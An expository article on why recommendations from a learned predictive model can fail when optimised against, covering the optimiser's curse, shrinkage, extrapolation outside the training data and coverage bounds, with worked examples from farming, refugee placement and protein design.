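# Optimising actions against a learned predictive model: why the highest-scoring choice can fail

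## From a prediction to a recommendation

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an estimate of its outcome, such as the travel time of a route or the yearly cost of a network of warehouses. People build such models to forecast, but they also use them to choose. A dispatcher can predict the travel time of every available route and send the van down the one with the shortest predicted time. Engineers do the same with proteins, chips and aircraft parts, where physically testing every candidate would cost too much or put someone at risk.

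A model that forecasts well can still recommend bad actions. The action with the best predicted result often turns out worse than predicted, and sometimes worse than what people did before they had the model. This happens partly because the model makes errors and partly because people choose the action it scores highest.

### Fitting, searching, choosing

*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the usual method, which starts with a dataset of past actions and their measured results. These cases come from a probability distribution called the training distribution, which reflects whatever people happened to try. An analyst then fits a function $\hat f$ (read "f-hat"), called the learned model, to the data. The function is typically a neural network, and the analyst adjusts its parameters to make the average squared difference between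 predicted and measured results as small as possible.

A search procedure then looks for the candidate with the highest predicted value. With forty candidates it can score all forty. With more possible proteins than anyone could list, it usually starts from a known design and takes many small steps, each in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,\nabla \hat f(a_t),$$

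where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The design at the end of the walk is the recommendation. Call it $a^*$, the chosen action, and treat it as the candidate with the highest score, although a search by small steps may stop short of that. Write $f(a)$ for the true value of an action, meaning the result it would really bring, on average where luck plays a part.

Sometimes we need to choose a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a shop needs a policy to show different products to different visitors. The same arithmetic applies if $a$ stands for a whole policy and $f(a)$ for its average result.

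Advice also needs to be compared with a baseline action $b$, which is what people would have done without the model. In design problems, this is often the best design anyone has already tested. *Designs from data* (Kumar and Geng, 2021) treats beating it as a basic requirement, since anybody can look up the best past design without training a model. The paper also explains how a model could beat it. Suppose the true value is a sum of separate contributions, one per component, and the dataset contains the best version of every component but no design that combines them all. A model that learns the additive structure can combine them. Choosing a design outside the dataset is therefore not a mistake in itself, because improvements can be found there too.

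How much harm an error does depends on whether anyone can measure again before acting. In online use, the analyst tries a recommended action, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats. In offline use, the analyst has only the fixed dataset, so the recommendation gets its first real test when somebody acts on it. Kim and colleagues describe the offline case as active learning with zero rounds. Uncertainty about an action's value is a reason to try it online, where the result is informative, but a reason to avoid it offline.

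### Harm depends on a difference between two errors

Define the error of the learned model at an action as

$$e(a) = \hat f(a) - f(a).$$

A positive error is an overestimate. Rearranging gives $f(a) = \hat f(a) - e(a)$. Write that line once for the chosen action and once for the baseline, subtract, and the result is

$$f(a^*) - f(b) = \big[\hat f(a^*) - \hat f(b)\big] - \big[e(a^*) - e(b)\big].$$

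The left side is the true gain from following the advice. The first bracket on the right is the predicted gain, which we can compute from the model before acting. This gain is never negative when the baseline was among the candidates, because the search chose the highest score. The second bracket is the difference in error, which we can't know without measuring it. The advice does harm exactly when the difference in error exceeds the predicted gain.

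A model might predict a value of 4.5 for a baseline whose true value is 4.4, and 6.0 for a chosen action whose true value is 3.0. The predicted gain is 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. But the model overestimates the baseline by 0.1 and the chosen action by 3.0, a difference of 2.9. The true gain is therefore 1.5 − 2.9 = −1.4, so a user who switches from the baseline to the chosen action ends up 1.4 worse off.

Had the model overestimated both actions by 3.0, the errors would have cancelled and the true gain would have been the predicted 1.5. A model can therefore be badly wrong about every value and still rank the actions correctly, provided it is wrong by the same amount everywhere. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives the corresponding identity for policies that control simulated robots, and its experiments include a case similar to the worked example.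 Ariq and Ahmad took controllers for a running robot and trained them further against a learned simulator that they held fixed. For one controller, the predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9 while the true return fell from 328.8 to 150.0. The error grew from 42.8 to 222.9, an increase of 180.1 that far exceeded the predicted gain of 1.3. That controller was an extreme case. Across the ten they retrained for this robot, the predicted return fell on average by 4.56 and the true return by 22.43, so the simulator usually predicted some of the decline, but far too little.

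A tiny error can reverse the ranking of two actions. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example in which the first action wins a prize $c$ with probability 1/2, and the learned model predicts this correctly. The second wins it with probability $1/2 - \epsilon/2$, but the model predicts $1/2 + \epsilon/2$. The model ranks the wrong action first however small $\epsilon$ is, but the loss is only $c\epsilon/2$. More generally, if the error at every candidate is at most $\delta$ in absolute value, the second bracket of the identity is at most $2\delta$, and so is the loss. A large loss therefore requires a large error at either the chosen action or the one that is actually best.

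### Disappointment, a missed best and harm

People who say a model's advice failed may mean that the result fell short of the prediction. This is called disappointment, and it occurs when $e(a^*)$ is positive. They may instead mean that a better action was available, which is usually measured by regret, the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the chosen one. Or they may mean that the advice did harm, leaving the user worse off than the baseline would have. The figures in the table are invented, and throughout it the true value of the baseline is 4.4 and that of the best available action is 5.2.

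| Case | Predicted, baseline | Predicted, chosen | True, chosen | Overestimate | Regret | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing, yet the best choice | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Disappointing, not the best, still a gain | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Disappointing and harmful | 4.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| Harmful without disappointment | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | none | 1.1 | −0.3 |

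The last row is unusual. The model underestimated the chosen action only slightly, but it underestimated the baseline by 0.5, so a worse action got the highest score. This is probably rare when most of the data describe current practice, and less rare otherwise. In every case, if the baseline was among the candidates, harm means that the search missed the best action, because the baseline was better than the chosen action.

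The highest-scoring choices can turn out only slightly worse than predicted. *CHORD* (2026) uses learned models to rank designs for stellarators (fusion devices that hold a plasma in a twisted magnetic field) before a physics simulator checks the designs. On a measure where lower is better, the models all predicted slightly too low for the selected designs, by 0.04 to 0.08 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or roughly 9 to 17 per cent. Yet 199 of the 200 selected designs were feasible, and the remaining one missed a limit of 0.725 by less than 0.001.

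A study of Amazon's spare-parts stock also found that a recommendation was well worth following even though the learned model had overestimated many of the selected options. Maragno, Caserta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design*, grouped 246 North American fulfilment centres into clusters, each supplied from a central site. A learned model scored possible clusters quickly, and a slow, exact inventory model evaluated the final network. When the search ranked clusters by the learned model's average prediction, the model had overestimated 68 per cent of the clusters in the final network; a more cautious scoring rule cut this to 28 per cent. With the cautious rule, the networks saved 30.5 per cent more than networks built from exact evaluations alone. These savings were calculated with the inventory model, and the plan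 had not yet been tried in any warehouse.

Missing the best action may also matter very little. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) points out that counting wrong choices gives a near-tie the same weight as any other mistake, and that regret is a better measure of severity. Choosing an action worth 5.19 when the best is worth 5.20 counts as a wrong choice, but the regret is only 0.01.

### What a low test error leaves open

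Analysts usually judge a model by its held-out test error. They set aside a random part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and average its errors on the part set aside. This average estimates how far off the model will be on a new case from the training distribution.

A search returns the candidate where $\hat f$ is highest, not a fresh case drawn from that distribution. A prediction can be high because the true value is high or because the model overestimates it. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe how overestimates steer a search that moves in small steps towards designs that score well but perform badly.

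A model can be accurate on almost every candidate and still lead to the worst recommendation. In an extreme example, 10,000 candidate actions have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a model scores every one correctly except the worst, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 11. The mean squared error is about 0.012, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for, is above 0.998. A random test on 100 candidates would miss the error 99 times in 100, but a search for the highest score would always recommend that worst action. If the model instead scored it at −11, the mean squared error would be the same, but the search would recommend the best action.

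Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a model with an $R^2$ arbitrarily close to 1 can still lead to the worst possible choice, and that of two models with identical squared error, one can produce zero regret and the other maximal regret. They also prove that a model's choices fall within $\epsilon$ of the best on every possible list of candidates if and only if the model never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than $\epsilon$. Accuracy therefore helps only to the extent that it prevents such reversals.

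Real models are seldom as extreme as the invented one, but the link between test error and outcome is often weak. Kumar and Geng reported in 2021 that some researchers validated their models only on the best designs in the data, and that this seemed to work reasonably well, but later results are less encouraging. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of learned model eight times each and measured their squared error on high-scoring designs kept out of training. They then ranked the models by that error and by the quality of the designs each one led to. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none, was 0.23 for a robot-design task and −0.24 for a DNA-binding task. Ranking the models by how well they picked out the top designs gave higher correlations of 0.64 and 0.52. In Ma and Zhao's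 experiments on 432 fitted models, the rank correlation between $R^2$ and regret fell as low as 0.33 in one condition, so accuracy helps to identify models that lead to good choices, but not reliably.

Testing how well the model ranks random cases does not fully solve this problem. Maragno and colleagues found that their model's predictions and rankings both became less accurate among the high-scoring candidates that the search produced. According to *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs is the main source of error in the final choice.

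For some problems, no amount of care in fitting will help. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies coverage functions, which measure the total covered by a chosen set of items, such as the number of people reached by at least one of $k$ selected messengers. An analyst can learn these functions accurately from a moderate number of samples. If the analyst can query any set, a simple algorithm also achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best value. Yet from samples alone, no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $2^{-\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$ of the best value, which shrinks towards zero as the number of items $n$ grows. The proof hides one good group of items among bad groups that look similar. Small sampled sets have the same value whichever group is good, and large ones contain other items that mask the difference,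 so the samples don't reveal where the best set lies. The theorem is about missing the best set rather than causing harm, since, as Balkanski and colleagues remark, matching the best set in the sample is trivial.

In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that for several standard search methods, it is enough for the model to be accurate at the points the search visits, however poor it is elsewhere. This accuracy is hard to check in offline use, because the search path is known only after the model has been fitted, when the analyst can no longer take measurements along it.

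### Where the error at the chosen action comes from

When many predictions carry random error, the highest is likely to be an overestimate by chance, an effect that decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. The chosen action may also be an out-of-distribution input, one that is absent or very rare in the training distribution, so the data hardly constrain its prediction. Searching for a high score may also turn up an adversarial input, one that the model scores far above its true value. Finally, the measured results may be a proxy, a quantity used in place of the real goal, such as clicks in place of satisfaction.

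When the measured quantity is only a proxy for the real goal, even a perfect prediction of it can recommend the wrong action. The identity gives the true gain only if $f$ is the value of the real goal, so that $e$ includes the gap between goal and proxy. However, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in a simplified model of language-model training that some errors in a proxy are harmless and some even speed up progress on the real goal.

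One failure may have several of these causes. In *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better aircraft wings, the learned model's errors average zero over randomly chosen designs, but the model tends to overrate the designs that a search selects. Its errors also vary most far from the training data, and the search tends to move in that direction. If a wing performs worse than predicted, both selection for favourable chance errors and sparse training data may have inflated its score, and one test of that wing would not distinguish between these causes.

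## Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates

The optimiser's curse occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that if we collected the training data many times and refitted the model each time, its predictions for a given action would average out at the true value. In any single fit, some predictions are still too high and others too low, and the search favours the ones that are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it enough.

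### Why the top estimate is too high on average

If every estimate is unbiased, it's tempting to conclude that the highest one must be unbiased too. But unbiasedness is a property of one fixed action, and the action with the highest score changes with the noise. The proof gets around this by bringing in the action with the highest true value, $a^\circ$, which stays the same whatever the noise does:

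$$\hat f(a^*) - f(a^*) \;\ge\; \hat f(a^*) - f(a^\circ) \;\ge\; \hat f(a^\circ) - f(a^\circ).$$

The first inequality holds because no action has a higher true value than $a^\circ$, and the second because no action has a higher score than $a^*$. Averaged over the noise, the right-hand side is zero because the estimate of $a^\circ$ is unbiased, so the overestimate at the chosen action averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if $a^\circ$ is certain to get the top score. The proof does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution, and the errors of different actions may be correlated.

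### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate equals zero plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. All $n$ estimates fall below a value $v$ with probability $\Phi(v)^n$, where $\Phi(v)$ is the probability that a single one does. The expected value of the highest is therefore

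$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v \, n\,\Phi(v)^{n-1}\varphi(v)\,dv,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. For three options this comes to 0.85. If the noise has a standard deviation of $10,000, someone who picks the best-looking of three equally good projects should expect to get about $8,500 less than predicted.

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the noise |
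|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The figures for up to ten options come from Smith and Winkler. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws as 5.015, and the expected maximum is half of that. The last two figures come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which approximates the expected maximum of $n$ draws as $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$. The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of options, so the expected disappointment from searching a thousand options is only about twice that from searching ten.

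Options of equal value are the worst case in one sense, because there is no difference between them to detect. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the best option gets the top score 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. With a spacing of 2 the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21, and with a spacing of 3 they are 98 per cent and 0.07. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper had 0.22, 0.05 and 0.00 because of a simulation error, and Ben-Haim's notes still give those numbers.

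The average overestimate also depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the higher estimate is too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If the errors are always equal, the average overestimate is zero. If they are always opposite, one estimate is always 1 too high, so the average is 1.

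A policy makes a separate choice in each situation, and averaging over situations doesn't cancel the overestimates. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) describes this for decision trees, where an analyst picks the better-looking of two options in each branch and then averages the predicted payoffs. With equally good options and unit noise, the expected overestimate is 0.56 in every branch, so it is the same for the whole tree, however many branches there are. A recommender system makes this kind of choice each time it shows a visitor the item with the highest predicted click rate.

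### A bad forecast or a bad choice

Gelman stresses that the curse in his setting inflates the forecast but that the decisions themselves are fine. This is true whenever all the estimates are equally noisy, their errors are independent, and the analyst has no other reason to expect one option to be better than another. The option with the highest estimate then also has the highest expected true value, so it is still the best choice.

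In fact, a wider search then helps. Suppose that true values vary across options with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 too. Half the variance of the estimates is noise, so on average half of the height of any estimate above the mean is noise. The best of ten estimates averages 2.18 above the mean, of which 1.09 is real and 1.09 is disappointment. With a thousand options, both figures rise to 2.29. The forecast gets worse as the search widens, but the action gets better. (Other kinds of error can break this pattern, and in language-model training a stronger search can eventually make the true result worse.)

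When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest can also mean picking a worse option. A reader's comment on lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but to get each label the reader rolled two twenty-sided dice and added their difference to 45. The nine labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than the label states and 5 fewer than the accurately labelled box holds. Rolling again would usually lead to the same mistake, because at least one of the nine noisy labels will exceed 50 about 94 per cent of the time.

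The accurately labelled box is like a baseline action, such as current practice. People have usually measured the baseline's results many times, so its estimate contains little noise, while a new design may have only a rough prediction. With enough rough predictions, at least one will probably exceed the baseline's estimate even if every new design is worse.

### Auctions and regression to the mean

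The optimiser's curse is easy to confuse with the winner's curse, which Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described in 1971. When several companies bid to drill a tract that is worth roughly the same to all of them, each makes its own estimate of the oil in the ground. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid most, so the winner has usually overestimated the oil. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class, where the average bid will probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

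The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse both come from taking the maximum of several noisy estimates. The winner's curse arises in auctions, where many bidders each estimate the value of the same object, and the optimiser's curse arises when one person estimates the value of many options. The winning bidder pays for the overestimate, and if everyone bids their own estimate, the winner's expected loss grows with each additional bidder. But someone choosing among equally noisy options loses nothing by adding more of them. Bidders also need a different remedy, because each sees only one estimate. EconPort, an economics teaching site, advises them to assume that their estimate is the highest and to discount it before bidding. Some economists and statisticians now also use "winner's curse" for selection among one's own estimates, so the term can mean either effect.

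Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. It occurs even when nobody selects anything, and it affects low scores as well as high ones, so the worst performer in a noisy test usually improves on a retest. The optimiser's curse occurs when somebody picks the top result and treats its score as a forecast.

MIT's *How to avoid a "winner's curse" for social programs* (2024) describes a 1980s test of JOBSTART, a job-training programme, in 13 American cities. Twelve showed minimal benefit, but in San Jose participants earned about $6,500 a year more than their peers after a few years. Officials then tried the programme in 12 other cities and did not get the same result. If the programme had been equally effective in all 13 original cities and the estimates equally noisy, chance alone would have put the highest estimate an expected 1.67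 standard errors above the true effect. The later failure fits that explanation but doesn't rule out a real local advantage in San Jose.

### Shrinking the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the analyst would have expected beforehand. This prior expectation is a probability distribution over true values. If it is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate $v$ has independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior mean, which is the expected true value after seeing the estimate:

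$$\tilde f = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(v-m).$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisier estimates harder. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 2.0 with a noise variance of 3, and option B has an estimate of 1.2 with a noise variance of 0.25. A's estimate is multiplied by 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which shrinks it to 0.50. B's is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which shrinks it to 0.96. B now ranks above A, although under these assumptions there is still about a 32 per cent chance that A is the better option.

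If the prior and the noise model are right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment completely. The estimates determine which option that is, and its expected true value given those estimates is, by definition, its posterior mean. The raw estimates are unbiased in a less useful sense, as an average over the noise with the true values held fixed. A decision-maker knows the estimates but not the true values, so the relevant average is over the true values that could lie behind those estimates.

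*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a short proof that shrinkage also improves the choice. Shrinkage picks the option with the highest posterior mean, so no other rule using the same estimates can pick one with a higher expected true value. Shrinkage therefore beats choosing the highest raw estimate on average, unless the two rules always agree. Lower confidence bounds, which score each option by a deliberately cautious estimate, also penalise noisy options, but they aren't meant to be accurate forecasts.

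### Where the prior and the noise figures come from

Ben-Haim objects that an analyst may have no good source for these probability distributions, and readers of lukeprog's post raised the same doubt. The ranking of A and B depends on the prior. If true values vary with a variance of 9 instead of 1, A's estimate shrinks only to 1.50 and B's to 1.17, which puts A ahead again. The two tie when the prior standard deviation is about 1.97, so an analyst who uses 2 when the correct value is 1 will choose A instead of B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people's priors are generally too wide because they express ignorance, and that some of the disappointment therefore remains.

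With many options, the estimates can be used to infer the prior. If the true values and the noise are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the estimates. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 3, the true values have a variance of about 1, which gives a shrinkage fraction of 0.25. This result depends heavily on knowing the noise variance accurately. If it were 3.6 instead of 3, the variance of the true values would be only about 0.4 and the fraction would be 0.1.

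Ben-Haim discusses an alternative that requires no prior. The decision-maker states the lowest acceptable value and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it. If we measure errors in standard deviations of each option's noise, the decision-maker picks B when the lowest acceptable value is below about 0.88 and A when it is higher. The difficulty is now in choosing that value rather than a prior, though a manager may find the value easier to state.

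An analyst who only wants to remove the bias from a forecast can keep the chosen option and correct its predicted value. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) derives estimates and confidence intervals that account for an option having been selected for its high score. A simpler method splits the data into two independent halves, chooses the option with estimates from one half, and forecasts its value with the estimate from the other. Luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the forecast is unbiased if the second set of estimates is unbiased for every option. However, each half contains less data, so the choice or the forecast becomes noisier. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error, similarly uses one estimator to pick the best next action and a separate one to estimate its value.

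### Errors that similar actions share

Most of the numbers so far assume that each option's error is independent of the others. A learned model's errors usually aren't independent, because the same fitted parameters produce its predictions for similar options. If a model overrates one aircraft wing, for example, it will probably overrate other wings of similar shape.

Shared errors can make the curse milder. If a thousand equally good wings fall into ten families, each with one shared error, the search is choosing among ten errors, and the expected disappointment is 1.54 standard deviations instead of 3.24. But shared errors are harder to notice. The best twenty candidates may all come from one overrated family, and their agreement doesn't show whether the family is good. An analyst who judged the noise by how much predictions differ between neighbouring designs would see hardly any and shrink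 the estimates too little. Bayes' rule can handle correlated errors, but the analyst must specify a joint prior for the values of all the actions and a model of how their errors vary together.

Splitting the data fails if both halves lead to the same mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which refugees can be resettled in one of two cities. A refugee's outcome is $bx$ in either city, where $x$ is a personal characteristic that averages zero and $b$ is a positive number. Almost everyone in the data went to city B. The analyst fits a model with one coefficient for the effect of $x$ in both cities and another for any extra effect of $x$ in city B. Data from B determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is $b$. Ridge regression, a common fitting method that keeps coefficients small, sets each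 to $b/2$.

Predictions for city B are then correct, since the two halves add up to $b$. In city A only the first coefficient applies, so the model predicts $bx/2$. For a refugee with $x = -1$, the prediction is $-b$ in B and $-b/2$ in A, so A has the higher score although the move would achieve nothing. Averaged over all refugees, the predicted result of choosing the higher-scoring city is too high by $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.2b$. A second model fitted to fresh data splits the coefficient in the same way, so it predicts the same false gain. Held-out test error doesn't reveal the problem either, because so few people in the data went to A.

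Bastani and colleagues then built a more realistic simulation with 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, and every location was full, so no reassignment could change the expected number of people in work. They fitted models to 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to place 1,000 new ones, and repeated the exercise 250 times. A published procedure that scores placements with the same model that chose them estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero. Published studies that used this kind of evaluation on real refugee data had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

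Re-evaluating the placements with models fitted to resampled data removed most of the bias for one type of random forest, reduced it for boosted trees but left it large, and did not reduce it for a penalised logistic regression. The simulation shows that this way of evaluating placement schemes would produce a large estimated benefit whether or not there was a real one. As Bastani and colleagues make clear, it doesn't show that the published schemes fail to help refugees. The practice is common. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that fit a model and then optimise a decision with it. Of these, 53 measured the benefit with a model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model that had made the decision.

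An unbiased check is possible when past assignments were random with known probabilities. It uses only the people whose actual placement matches the recommended one, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. With 43 locations such matches are rare, and in the simulation the estimates were too noisy to show whether the recommended placements had helped.

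## Recommendations outside the training data

The optimiser's curse comes from noise in the estimates, but a learned model can also fail without noise if the search goes beyond the cases in the training data.

Suppose a farmer wants to choose a dose of fertiliser. At a dose of $x$ kilograms per hectare, the true yield in tonnes per hectare is

$$f(x) = 2 + 0.08x - 0.0005x^2.$$

The yield rises to 5.2 at a dose of 80 and then falls, because too much fertiliser damages the crop. The farmer doesn't know this formula. Past doses are spread evenly from 20 to 60, the usual dose is 40, and the yields were recorded without error. An analyst fits a straight line by least squares and gets $\hat f(x) \approx 2.73 + 0.04x$.

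Within the range of the data, the line is never wrong by more than 0.14, and it accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in yield. The analyst then searches all doses from 0 to 160 for the highest prediction. Since the line always rises, the search selects 160, where the predicted yield is 9.13. The true yield there is 2.0, the same as with no fertiliser and less than half the yield from the usual dose.

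| Dose | Predicted yield | True yield | Predicted minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.53 | 3.40 | 0.13 |
| 40 (usual) | 4.33 | 4.40 | −0.07 |
| 60 | 5.13 | 5.00 | 0.13 |
| 80 (best) | 5.93 | 5.20 | 0.73 |
| 120 | 7.53 | 4.40 | 3.13 |
| 160 (chosen) | 9.13 | 2.00 | 7.13 |

The error is $0.0005(x-40)^2 - 0.07$, so it grows with the square of the distance from the usual dose. Raising the dose from 40 to 160 has a predicted gain of 4.8, but the error is 7.2 higher at 160, so the true gain is −2.4.

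The best dose lies outside the observed range, and any dose between 60 and 120 is better than the usual one. Limiting the search to the observed range would have given a dose of 60, which gains 0.6, or 0.2 less than the best dose. But the data don't show where the yield stops rising.

Even with the right formula, predictions far from the data can be unreliable. A quadratic curve fitted to exact yields would recover the truth. But if the data come from 100 fields whose yields vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the quadratic's prediction is about 0.045 at a dose of 40 and 3.6 at a dose of 160, which is 80 times as large. The effect of a small error in the estimated curvature grows with distance from the data. The analyst also has to assume that the yield is quadratic beyond 60, where there are no fields to test this.

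### What counts as out of distribution

A dose of 160 is out of distribution in the strictest sense, because the training distribution gives zero probability to any dose near it. Most cases are less clear-cut, and it helps to have a scale. Let $p(a)$ be the density of the training distribution at an input $a$, and let $q(a)$ be the density of the distribution that the recommendations come from. The density ratio

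$$w(a) = \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

is large where the recommendations are common and the training examples rare, and infinite where there could be recommendations but never training examples. The density $p(a)$ alone is a poor scale because it depends on the units. Measuring doses in grams instead of kilograms divides every density by 1,000, but it leaves the ratio unchanged.

Checking each input separately can fail to show that a recommendation lies outside the training data. Suppose that fields with more fertiliser also tend to get more water, with a correlation of 0.9, and that both quantities follow a normal distribution. A field might have fertiliser 1.5 standard deviations above average and water 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual on its own, since about 13 per cent of fields are at least that far from the average on each input. But only about one field in six billion has a combination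 as unusual as this one.

With many inputs, nearly every combination is missing from the data. A design with 20 components and five familiar versions of each has about 95 trillion combinations, so a million measured designs cover one in 95 million. These gaps needn't matter if the components contribute separately, as in Kumar and Geng's example of combining the best version of each, but they do matter when components interact. Suppose two soil treatments each add one tonne when used alone, and no farmer has used both. A model that adds the effects predicts a gain of two tonnes, but the same data would be just as likely if the treatments together killed the crop. Kim and colleagues note that changing a single amino acid can abruptly alter a protein's properties.

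A search for high predictions tends to move towards inputs outside the training data. Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, tracked this in a laboratory experiment to design the protein shell of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. They fitted a model to existing sequences, used it to search in small steps for sequences with higher predictions, and then made and tested sequences from every stage of the search. The predictions rose steadily, as they must when the search maximises them. The squared error also rose sharply, even though it was low on randomly held-out training data. Most of the sequences from late in the search lacked basic properties of a working protein.

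The same paper describes a simple way to estimate the density ratio. The analyst trains a classifier to distinguish training examples from new designs, using equal numbers of each. An ideal classifier would give input $a$ a probability $\rho(a) = q(a)/(q(a)+p(a))$ of being a new design. Rearranging gives $\rho(a)/(1-\rho(a)) = q(a)/p(a)$, so the classifier's odds are the density ratio. The estimate is least reliable at the extremes. If there are no training examples near a design, $\rho$ is close to 1, and whether the odds are a thousand or a million may depend more on the classifier than on the data.

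### How much a low test error guarantees

The density ratio links the error on the training distribution to the error on the recommendations. If actions come from $q$, their expected absolute error is

$$\mathbb{E}_q|e(a)| = \int q(a)\,|e(a)|\,da = \int p(a)\,\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\,|e(a)|\,da \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_p|e(a)|,$$

where $C$ is the largest value of $q(a)/p(a)$. The second step multiplies and divides by $p(a)$, and the last one replaces every ratio with the largest. This is the coverage bound. If the recommendations follow the training distribution exactly, $C$ is 1. If they all fall within a region that holds 0.2 per cent of the training distribution, and follow the training distribution inside it, $C$ is 500.

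Suppose outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the average error on the training distribution is 0.01. With $C = 500$, the coverage bound on the average error of the recommendations is 5, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. The recommendations could in fact all be wrong by 1. The model could be perfect in 99 per cent of training cases and wrong by 1 in the rest, and the recommendations could all fall in that 1 per cent. The bound rules out complete failure only if $C$ is below 100.

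The squared error gives a tighter limit, because squaring gives more weight to the rare large mistakes that make the other bound so weak. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected error under $q$ is at most the root-mean-square error under $p$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w(a)^2]}$. In the example with a region of 0.2 per cent, that factor is $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 would limit the expected error to 0.22.

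The bound can also show when advice is safe to follow. Suppose the alternative is to keep choosing actions as people did in the data, and let $\epsilon$ be the model's average absolute error on those choices. The true gain from switching is then at least the predicted gain minus $(C+1)\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 20$, switching is a real improvement on average whenever the predicted gain is above 0.21.

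For the farm, recommending doses spread evenly between 58 and 60 gives $C = 20$. The line's average absolute error on the training distribution is 0.051, so the bound is about 1.03, although the actual average error on those doses is 0.11. For a dose of 160, $C$ is infinite and there is no bound. $C$ is also infinite for any single exact dose, even one inside the data, because a single point has zero probability under a continuous distribution. The analyst then needs a further assumption to get a bound, such as that neither the yield nor the prediction changes much between neighbouring doses. When many decisions follow one another, the errors can also accumulate.

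### Learnable functions that nobody can optimise from samples

For some functions, no method can avoid these failures, as Balkanski and colleagues proved for the problem of choosing $k$ messengers to reach as many people as possible. In their framework, optimisation from samples, an algorithm receives a list of sets of messengers and the exact number of people each set reaches. The sets are drawn independently from some distribution, and the number of sets may grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$, the number of messengers. The algorithm must, with high probability, return a set of at most $k$ messengers whose expected reach is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible.

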